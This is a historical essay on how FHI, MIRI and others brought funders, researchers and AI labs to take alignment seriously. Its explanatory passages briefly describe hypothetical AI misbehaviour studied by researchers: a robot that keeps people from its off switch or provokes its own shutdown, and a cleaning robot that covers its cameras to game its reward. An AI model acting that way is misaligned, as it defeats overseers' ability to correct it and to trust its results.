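The largest award was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a research center on AI strategy. Two more went to researchers whom Oxford counted as FHI staff. Owain Evans got $227,212 to study how an AI could learn people's values from their imperfect choices, and Owen Cotton-Barratt got $119,670 to work out which safety projects deserve priority. MIRI's researchers received two awards. Benja Fallenstein got $250,000 for work on aligning superintelligence, and Katja Grace got $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI.

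FHI received about six times as much as MIRI, but about two-thirds of the money went to others. Most of the winners were university computer scientists, and Russell alone received $342,727, more than MIRI's two awards combined.

The three different figures reported for what FHI received are compatible. The $1.5 million that Brundage and Khatchadourian reported is the award for the center alone. Sandberg's $1.8 million also includes the awards to Evans and Cotton-Barratt, which bring the exact total to $1,846,882. The "£1 million" in the Oxford Martin School's headline is the center's $1.5 million converted into pounds.

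All three figures somewhat overstate FHI's income, because FHI shared the center with CSER at Cambridge, and FLI listed Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organization in Oxford. FHI's share was therefore probably below $1.8 million, but still far larger than MIRI's.

### FHI's and MIRI's income compared

| Recipient | Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
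| FHI | Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| FHI | Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| FHI | FLI | 2015 | $1.85 million, partly shared with Cambridge |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million, much of it unspent |
| MIRI | Thiel Foundation | All years | Over $1.6 million |
| MIRI | Tallinn | All years | $1.6 million |
| MIRI | FLI | 2015 | $0.3 million |
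| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | All years | $15.9 million |

FHI's early income had little to do with alignment. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers shared a risk because they all relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. Sandberg admits that this was "not a natural fit." The Martin School first granted £1.3 million for FHI's work on long-term questions in general, then £1.2 million for the study of future technology. These funders supported the institute where Bostrom wrote his book, but they had not made alignment a priority, and FHI had not needed to persuade them that it was one.

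The 2018 award also funded much besides alignment. Open Philanthropy describes it as a series of awards over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and broad questions about humanity's long-term future. The largest parts were for a training program led by Cotton-Barratt and for staff working on biosecurity and the governance of AI. Some of the money depended on whether FHI could hire successfully. Open Philanthropy's page lists a maximum of £13,428,434, exactly £100,000 more than the figure on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Sandberg's £13.3 million matches the lower figure. A separate gift of £323,646 supported Allan Dafoe's research at FHI on the international politics of AI.

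When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it said it had strong reservations about the institute's research. The following year, an outside expert in machine learning praised one of MIRI's results highly, and Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It was still skeptical on balance because of its technical advisers' views, but it thought the work had some chance of proving extremely valuable.

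The funding gap nearly closed over the years. FHI's two main grants from Open Philanthropy were worth up to about $20 million, compared with MIRI's $15.9 million. FHI's money also covered other subjects, and much of it went unspent, so MIRI may have spent more of Open Philanthropy's money on alignment.

MIRI has since found other supporters, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who has given $5.4 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that MIRI raised about $3.4 million in its first fundraiser since 2019, the best result in its history. These gifts came long after alignment had become a recognized cause, so they are weak evidence of who made it one.

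### Why grant totals don't measure influence

A grant shows how much a funder trusts an organization to use money well, not where the funder got the idea of paying for that kind of work. A funder may be persuaded by one organization and give the money to another. So although FHI received far more than MIRI in 2015 and MIRI caught up later, these figures don't show which of them persuaded funders to support alignment.

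Tallinn, the clearest example, credited SIAI with showing him the problem but said in the same conversation that it already had enough money. His gifts to SIAI would greatly understate the influence he credited it with. Karnofsky likewise learned of the problem from MIRI's supporters, in conversations in 2007. He judged MIRI harshly for years and had reservations about its research in 2016, but its supporters had still brought the problem to his attention.

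The size of a grant also depends on how much an organization can absorb and how well the funder knows its staff. Several former FHI colleagues were involved in grantmaking. Beckstead, once of FHI, investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired to work on AI safety, helped FLI run its 2015 grant round, surveyed the field for Karnofsky that year, and then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. FHI therefore influenced funders partly by training some of the people who later advised them, which no list of grants shows. Their presence may also have helped FHI win Open Philanthropy's confidence.

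Success in spreading a concern can cost an organization money. Peter noticed in 2016 that MIRI's usual donors were giving no more than before, although its ideas had become much more respectable. He suspected that some had enjoyed backing one side in a fight that was now ending. Other groups were also competing for the same donations.

Open Philanthropy's largest AI safety grant of 2017, $30 million, went to OpenAI. That was about eight times its award to MIRI that year and roughly fifteen times its award to FHI. Karnofsky had changed his mind before OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015.

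## What moved researchers

Donors can fund alignment research only if somebody wants to do it. Many of those who took up the work were newcomers: students and young programmers who went into AI because it worried them. Most established AI researchers ignored the problem or laughed at it for years. Writing that attracts students may not influence their professors, so the two groups need separate evidence. There is much more evidence about the newcomers, because in 2020 the field's largest funder asked a group of them what had influenced them.

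### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on threats to humanity's long-term future or were interested in doing so. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what had helped these people so that it could make better grants. It invited 242 people whose careers looked especially promising to its staff and advisers, and 217 replied. Each respondent could claim $200 for the questionnaire, which took about three hours. Many respondents worked on AI or planned to, but others worked on biosecurity or building the effective altruism movement, so the results don't describe alignment researchers alone.

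One part of the questionnaire listed 34 possible influences, including organizations, authors' works, online forums and local groups, and asked respondents how much each had helped or hindered their ability to do good. "Helped me a lot" added 10 points to an item's total, "helped" added 3 and "slightly helped" added 1. The three corresponding hindrance ratings subtracted the same amounts. Respondents could choose each of the two extreme answers only three times. They could also give the same item two ratings, which Open Philanthropy averaged. For example, someone who thought a blog had helped them but also slightly hindered them added (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 point to its total.

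Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, a rough guess at how much good that person's career would do. An item's score was its share of all the weighted points:

score = sum of (points × respondent's weight) for that item ÷ the same sum for all items

A respondent with a weight of 50 who gave FHI 3 points would therefore add 150 to its total, while one with a weight of 5 who gave it 10 points would add only 50.

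Of the three other measures, one counted how often people chose an item as one of the three on the list that had helped them most. The other two used open questions about what had mattered most in respondents' lives, which they answered before seeing the list. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one organization, author or forum as a top factor in their lives, then preferred a different one when they saw the list.

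Seven items did well on most of the measures: FHI, Bostrom's works, Yudkowsky's works, the philosopher Peter Singer's works, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking, did well on some measures but much worse on others. No item received more than 10 percent of the points.

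MIRI was also on the list, but it is in neither tier. This doesn't prove that it scored badly, because Open Philanthropy published only the top ten items on each measure and withheld the full ranking to protect the reputations of the others. When respondents named a training program that MIRI and CFAR ran together, Open Philanthropy gave each organization half the credit. It attributes CFAR's place in the second tier partly to its support for those programs.

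FHI therefore seems to have done better than MIRI as an institution, at least with these respondents. Bostrom's circle is harder to compare with Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's influence was spread over at least five items (his own works, MIRI, CFAR, LessWrong before 2017 and LessWrong since 2017), while Bostrom's was mostly in two, FHI and his works. Open Philanthropy also asked people not to count Yudkowsky's posts when they rated LessWrong. Influence spread over more items will tend to rank lower on each, and nobody has published the totals needed for a fair comparison.

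### What the survey missed

Rose thinks most of the reported influence dates from 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy wanted people who had recently come to its attention, and the median respondent had first encountered these ideas in 2015. By then *Superintelligence* was a bestseller and Musk had pledged his $10 million. The survey largely misses people who joined when MIRI was almost the only group working on the subject, so it probably understates the influence of MIRI and Yudkowsky before 2014. Even so, Yudkowsky's works ranked high, which is striking because he had finished most of the Sequences by 2009.

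Other biases are harder to assess. Some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked at organizations on the list, and Open Philanthropy, which funded many people in the field, could see who gave each answer. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list but thirteenth or fifteenth on the open questions, and Rose advises readers to mostly ignore its ranking.

The survey misses people who were put off. Respondents expressed negative feelings more often about the ten items linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, than about the other items. If some of those who stayed disliked that community, it probably drove others away, and they would not have received an invitation. This bias makes Yudkowsky's side look better than it should.

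Rose also sorted the respondents by how they had first heard of effective altruism, existential risk or related ideas. Personal contact was the most common route, but no individual had introduced more than two of the 217. About 4 percent came through a class at school or university, and fewer through Bostrom's work, according to Open Philanthropy. Yet Bostrom's works were among the most influential items overall, so he seems to have persuaded many people who had first heard of these ideas elsewhere. Some had come through *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil.

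Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger and less selective poll, gives a different picture. In it, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism, most often from a personal contact (16 percent) or 80,000 Hours (13 percent). LessWrong's share had fallen slightly since 2019 and was still falling in *EA Survey 2022*. Neither MIRI nor FHI appears in the 2020 results. But the survey covers the whole movement, including people who care mainly about global poverty. GiveWell, which recommends charities, came third when Rethink Priorities asked what had most helped respondents to do good. A somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents had come through LessWrong or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, so both seem to have recruited people for work on long-term risks.

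Newer surveys are less useful for this purpose because they mostly cover other topics. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the personalities and opinions of about 125 alignment researchers. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) are about which research might prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes the field has made.

### How MIRI and FHI trained people

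MIRI trained people by giving them hard mathematical problems. It ran a summer fellows program and workshops, and published a guide to the mathematics newcomers should learn. One problem on its research agenda was "corrigibility," or how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote a paper on corrigibility with Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

It is hard to design a robot that won't interfere with its own off switch. Suppose a robot expects to earn 10 points by finishing its work. If being switched off is worth only 2 points, the robot has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it is worth 20, the robot has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making the robot indifferent, so that it loses nothing by being switched off, also fails. Burden et al. (2023) explain in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic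 Discipline* that the robot can then take large risks and force a shutdown unless it gets one of the best outcomes. The paper left the problem open.

A student could start on a puzzle like this without a laboratory or a supervisor, which suited an organization with little money. The puzzle had much less to do with the neural networks that AI companies were building.

FHI could offer researchers a salary and an Oxford affiliation. After hiring Armstrong and Dewey, it took on interns and summer fellows, but Sandberg recalls that many job applicants were too focused on narrow topics. In 2018 FHI started the Research Scholars Programme, which let young researchers spend two years at the institute, and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students. These were its most ambitious training schemes, but alignment already had funders, researchers and laboratory teams by then, so the schemes can't be what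 attracted them.

Eleven safety researchers described their careers to Nonlinear, an organization that works on AI safety. Four had attended a program or workshop at MIRI or its predecessor, and two had spent time at FHI. Three said *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety. The group is not a random sample and includes no one who tried the field and gave up, but their accounts show how the influences combined.

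William Saunders read early rationalist and effective altruist writing in college, spent a year and a half at Google learning machine learning, and then joined MIRI's summer program and interned at FHI. In 2017 he published a paper with FHI's Owain Evans and others on having a person block an AI's most dangerous actions while it learns by trial and error. He later worked on alignment at OpenAI.

Ramana Kumar's story is better evidence for MIRI, and FHI plays no part in it. He started reading LessWrong around 2008 and learned about alignment from the Sequences while doing a doctorate on computer-checked proofs. He met collaborators at a MIRI workshop, and his work with Fallenstein won a grant from FLI. DeepMind was then setting up its safety team, and he joined in the second round of hiring.

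Alex Turner read the Harry Potter novel in 2016, but *Superintelligence* convinced him a year later that AI safety was a big problem. He was already working on a doctorate in AI. He taught himself mathematics from MIRI's guide, won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and changed both his research topic and his supervisor. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI all influenced him, as did the Berkeley center, which Stuart Russell had founded.

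### Stuart Russell

Russell was the first leading AI researcher to campaign on the problem, and neither institute can clearly take credit for persuading him. He had been thinking about it since at least the 1990s, when the first edition of his textbook with Norvig ended with the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. A later edition summarized Yudkowsky's views on friendliness, so Russell knew MIRI's case before *Superintelligence*.

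Russell began speaking out in 2013, on a panel at a major AI conference, and gave the keynote at FHI's Oxford conference that September. In April 2014 he published a newspaper article about the dangers of AI with Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's book came out that July, so it cannot have prompted Russell to start speaking out, although FHI had given him an audience the year before. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, had earlier said that Russell spoke up only after the book appeared, but he corrects this in *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of his arguments with colleagues.

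Russell's clearest early statement came in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge. He argued that if an AI's objective includes only some of the variables that describe the world, the AI will often push the others to extreme values, because it gives up nothing by doing so. For example, a driverless taxi whose only objective is to minimize journey time will drive as fast as it can, even if this sickens the passenger or endangers pedestrians. Anything people value but forget to specify is at risk. Russell concluded that the field should change its goal from building intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

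Yudkowsky's smiley faces and Bostrom's paperclips both illustrate how a machine can pursue the goal it was given in ways its designers didn't intend. Russell described this problem in terms engineers would recognize from their own work, where optimization programs often exploit something the user forgot to specify. He didn't need to assume that the machine was conscious or would suddenly improve itself.

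Russell's standing helped less than an outsider might expect. Krueger found that deep learning specialists dismissed him as a believer in "good old-fashioned AI," the older methods that deep learning had displaced. Donors were more impressed. Karnofsky, for example, counted Russell's agreement as evidence that the experts had no decisive objection.

### The argument in Bengio's laboratory

Krueger joined Yoshua Bengio's research group in Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He had taken Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks the year before and concluded that human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. He says the first was Evans, who later supervised him as an intern.

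Krueger has probably overlooked some people. Justin Shovelain, one of Nonlinear's eleven, was reading Yudkowsky in about 2003, chose his university courses with such risks in mind, and left a doctorate to work with SIAI. But very few people with this motive had reached a leading machine learning laboratory, so Krueger is an unusually good witness to what happened inside one.

Krueger expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry, to look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, someone asked what would happen after people built superhuman AI, and Krueger said it would "eat the earth." His colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy. Years later, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the risk of extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared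 for their careers.

In Krueger's account, Bostrom's book got the conversation going. The AI researchers he knew were annoyed by the press coverage and would have happily dismissed the subject, but they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the danger and sent the interview to his laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticizing FLI's open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

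This is some of the best evidence for FHI's side. Krueger had already seen similar arguments in "obscure corners of the internet" and thought them pretty good, but his colleagues hadn't come across them. They did hear about *Superintelligence*, though mostly through simplified newspaper stories. The book made the researchers argue, as Karnofsky had noticed from outside, but it didn't convince them. Krueger is a campaigner recalling events from more than a decade ago, but he reproduces his email from the time and credits a book he had no part in.

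Burden et al. credit both the attention from *Superintelligence* and the rise of deep learning, which they describe together as a "rallying cry" for talent and money. They say only that the book's publicity "may have" contributed to the growth in research that followed.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published a paper that gave machine learning researchers something to do about safety. They chose an everyday example, a robot that cleans an office, and described five ways it could cause an accident:

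- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its cameras.
- **Oversight.** It should throw away candy wrappers but not a lost phone, and it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
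- **Unfamiliar settings.** Habits that it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office.

A graduate student could study each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with existing software. The paper cited the literature on superintelligence but argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. A reader who thought Bostrom's predictions absurd could still work on reward hacking.

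According to Krueger, the paper and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference, held that year, gave the subject some legitimacy. Researchers he met at conferences stopped mocking him. When he explained that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and told him about their own work. But he felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they were too polite to discuss.

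The suspicion lasted for years. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compares it to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

*Concrete Problems* came partly out of the older circle. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, had written a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky in 2013. Amodei had complained to Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011 that SIAI's concepts were vague, and *Concrete Problems* offered more precise ones. MIRI and FHI had kept the question under discussion long enough for Amodei to argue about it, but the paper probably succeeded with his colleagues because it did not read like the work of either institute.

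### Hinton and Bengio

Bengio's position softened quickly after 2015. Krueger remembers him going from calling the worry nonsense to saying that a few people should probably think about it, though there were more pressing problems. Hinton also stayed out of the cause. Their resistance mattered because they had helped invent deep learning, and younger researchers followed their lead.

Most of the field came to alignment for a practical reason. By 2020, companies had capable language models that were hard to direct. Engineers used alignment methods to get models to do what users wanted, and this became a valuable skill. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger says this usefulness attracted researchers, which neither curiosity nor fear of extinction had done. The usual view became that alignment was obviously a problem but not a threat to human existence. He noticed a further change in 2021 and 2022,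 when professors who had been in AI as long as he had began asking him privately what they should do.

Hinton and Bengio changed their views publicly in 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He had believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did. He had also come to think that digital minds might have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one program can each learn something different and share it at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. Bengio said the abilities of ChatGPT and its successors had changed his mind. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or perhaps a century, and now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. In May, both men also signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger says he initiated, saying that reducing the risk of extinction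 from AI should be a global priority.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio gave a book or an institute as his main reason for concern. Both had heard the arguments long before, Hinton from Bostrom in person and Bengio from his own student. Hinton was already gloomy about AI in 2015, but he thought the danger was distant. He changed his mind because of the speed of progress, including progress in methods he had helped invent.

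## What moved the AI laboratories

Hinton and Bengio took up the subject later than some of the people who ran AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind, wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines in 2008, when hardly any professors would discuss it. People who said they feared AI also founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so nobody had to persuade any of the three companies to consider the problem. It is harder to say where the founders got the worry and how much it changed what their companies did.

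### Shane Legg before DeepMind

Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, traces his expectations about AI to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read in about 2001. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, that the book convinced him computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use so much of both would become increasingly valuable, and he expected somebody to find them. He also expected that during the 2020s programmers would be able to train a system on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 percent and has kept to that figure. According to a profile in TIME, he took his forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003.

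According to the article Dai cites, Legg first encountered the idea of human-level AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. He could have heard the idea from Yudkowsky and taken his dates for its arrival from Kurzweil. In both 2023 interviews, however, he credited Kurzweil and didn't mention Yudkowsky.

Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity he forecast, so a forecast alone doesn't show that Legg was worried. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is better evidence of when he began to worry. Most of it is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI considers every world that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions that should earn the most reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used AIXI to argue that people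 could study superintelligence scientifically before it existed.

In his last chapter, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and pointed out that humans dominate the earth through intelligence, not size or strength. A machine that surpassed them would be "a source of enormous power." He claimed only that nobody could rule out such a machine, not that it was likely. But he thought ethical thinking moves much more slowly than technology. People have debated racial and gender equality for centuries, and many still reject it. If researchers waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, they would have no time to work out what to do.

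In 2008, Legg called SIAI "perhaps the premier organisation" working on safe and beneficial AI. He listed the speakers at its 2007 conference and described Yudkowsky's writing on Friendly AI, noting that none of it had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. He mentioned Bostrom once, in a list of notable people who had warned about AI. So Legg knew of both groups but gave SIAI much more space, which is unsurprising because FHI was still working mainly on human enhancement. The Canadian Singularity Institute also awarded him a $10,000 prize.

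But Legg did not follow Yudkowsky uncritically. He told Yudkowsky that year that safety theory needed a concrete AI design to study, and he questioned other parts of Yudkowsky's thinking in comments on his posts. In one, he challenged Yudkowsky's formula for measuring the power of a mind. In another, he supposed that someone who spent ten years trying to define "right" would probably fail.

By 2009 Legg was warning the public. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave on Halloween to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. His last slide presented a vision of the early 2020s that he called "the Halloween Scenario."

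Legg gave his fullest answers in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, when DeepMind was about a year old. He called AI the "number 1 risk for this century," with an engineered disease a close second. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated the phrase when Google bought DeepMind. He put the chance that humanity would die out within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He thought the world should spend much more on the problem, but he saw the main obstacle as cultural, since the subject would stay on the fringe until researchers expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes. He also repeated his reply to Yudkowsky that it was hard to make something safe when nobody knew how it would work. Someone who believes this has a reason to build AI to learn how to control it.

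All of this came before *Superintelligence*, and Legg finished his thesis before Bostrom began the book, so it can't be why Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, worried about AI. SIAI is a more plausible influence, because Legg had read its work closely and praised it. But he had also read Good and Kurzweil, and he worked on the most complete mathematical theory of superintelligence then available, so he might well have reached the same view without SIAI.

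Legg's concern had little effect on DeepMind's hiring for several years. He told Patel that the company had "always" had a safety group, but also that it hired its first safety researcher in about 2013, three years after it opened. That researcher had already published on the subject, but he would take the job only part-time because he feared that giving up other AI research would hurt his career. Legg also made a point of raising the risks with job applicants, many of whom found the subject "completely bonkers." Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

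### How Hassabis met Thiel

DeepMind needed an investor in 2010, when few people would put money into AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that DeepMind's three founders all had a connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced one of them, Demis Hassabis, to Peter Thiel. Hassabis prepared for the meeting for a year. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became the company's first major backers.

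The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a history of DeepMind, told the story a little differently at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch, and didn't mention Yudkowsky. Mallaby said that Hassabis traveled to San Francisco for the Singularity conference and got Thiel's attention there by remarking that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited Hassabis to his house the next day, where he made his pitch.

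Both accounts could be true if Yudkowsky introduced the two men at the conference. Even without the introduction, SIAI would be partly responsible for the meeting, because it ran the Singularity Summit. Mallaby also said there was "no plan B," because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. If he is right, SIAI made a real difference to whether DeepMind got started. But it helped DeepMind to build AI, and neither account describes Thiel asking for safeguards in return for his money.

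Hassabis kept his distance from SIAI's circle. Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Bostrom uses this word for a world in which a single body makes the most important decisions. According to extracts in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research center to build a safe superintelligence, much as physicists had built the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. "Singleton" may be Mallaby's word and not Hassabis's, so it is only weak evidence that Hassabis had read Bostrom.

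FHI's first clear link to DeepMind is the talk Hassabis gave at its January 2011 conference. Sandberg includes a photograph of him on stage and describes DeepMind as "newly founded." The company already had Thiel's money, and its founders already had views about the risks, so FHI did not introduce them to the danger. The conference did give Hassabis a chance to see the early manuscript of *Superintelligence* more than three years before the book was published, and FHI may have influenced how he thought about the danger.

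### The sale to Google

Hassabis had promised his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then the price of talent rose. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students auctioned themselves. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early, and Google hired them for $44 million. Hassabis concluded that a small company could not compete and that he would have to sell the company.

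He and his co-founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would have to oversee any AGI it produced. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to the conditions. Google accepted them and paid about $650 million in January 2014.

This is the strongest evidence that safety mattered to a leading AI company before *Superintelligence* came out that July. The founders apparently gave up money for it. But they also had other reasons to prefer Google. Hassabis wanted access to its computers. He also tested Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, over dinner by praising augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about them as about AI, so Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI was.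 Mustafa Suleyman seems to have been the founder who pressed Google hardest for an ethics board, and he is less prominent than Legg or Hassabis in accounts of the early AI safety movement.

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The board did not do what the founders had hoped. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists DeepMind's experiments in oversight among a series of failed attempts to govern AI. The meeting also had an unintended result: two attendees, Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, later backed a competitor.

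### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

Musk seems to have learned about the danger from Hassabis. The two met in about 2012 at a conference that Thiel's fund had organized, and later had lunch at SpaceX. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk hadn't thought of that and was speechless. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology.

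Mallaby gives the same account, and it weakens part of the case for FHI. Musk was worried about AI about two years before he praised *Superintelligence*, and he had heard the warning from a man who was building AI. Bostrom did not start Musk's concern, though he may have deepened it or given him better arguments.

Musk tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked the computing power. Musk also fell out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. At Musk's birthday party, Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist," someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Musk told a court in April 2026 that this insult was the origin of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

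Musk was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he accused of betraying the organization's charitable mission. The documents released for the trial make his story look too simple. One exhibit listed by The Verge (2026) is an email exchange from June 2015 in which Altman gave Musk a five-part plan for an AI laboratory. Metz and colleagues date the party to July, which would put the plan before the insult.

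In the same email, Altman said he wanted the laboratory to build the first general AI and put it in the hands of individuals, which he thought was the safest way to distribute its power. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement." In a May email, he had told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first.

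These emails are better evidence than what either man said in court 11 years later, when both had reputations and a lot of money to defend. They show that Altman was thinking about safety but also wanted to beat Google, and he may have meant both. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes the central issue of Altman's testimony as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the case was about OpenAI's later change of structure, so the verdict doesn't settle why they founded it.

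### Altman's two statements

Altman has publicly credited both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, at different times and for different things. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* excellent and the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a second post the next month, he thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI.

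In February 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside mainstream opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI." He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

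Altman was partly taunting a critic in the second statement, so it supports MIRI's side less than it appears to. Yudkowsky thought that companies like OpenAI were likely to kill everyone, and Altman was thanking him for helping to create them. The post also suited Altman's interests, because it cast OpenAI's fiercest opponent as partly responsible for OpenAI. He wrote it more than seven years after the events it described and gave no details.

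Altman's taunt may still be accurate, and it would be more effective if it were. Metz and colleagues independently support his claim about DeepMind's funding. His claim about OpenAI has less support. He was in a position to know why he had started it, but he didn't mention Yudkowsky when he gave Musk his reasons in 2015, and when he recommended something to read that year, he chose Bostrom.

Yudkowsky may have mattered to OpenAI mainly through DeepMind. He introduced Hassabis to Thiel, Hassabis alarmed Musk, and DeepMind's sale to Google gave Musk and Altman a rival to worry about. If so, Yudkowsky was "critical," as Altman said, even if nobody at OpenAI's founding dinner had read the Sequences. Bostrom's influence was more direct but came later. Musk already feared AI when Bostrom's book appeared, and the book could at most have helped persuade Altman.

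OpenAI's choice of first advisers also suggests that fear of extinction was not its only motive. When it opened in December 2015, it listed Yoshua Bengio as an adviser, though he had played down the danger earlier that year. It did not list Bostrom or anyone from MIRI.

### Anthropic

The connection to the early safety movement is clearest at Anthropic. Dario Amodei discussed SIAI's ideas with Tallinn and Karnofsky in 2011 and led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years later. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked "on and off" about AGI safety. Amodei's interest in safety therefore began well before *Superintelligence*, and he had heard about it from Legg, the most worried of DeepMind's founders, as well as from SIAI's supporters.

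Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its work on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. Training them was expensive. According to a timeline OpenAI published, its leaders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computers. Musk left in 2018 after failing to take control, and in 2019 OpenAI formed a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

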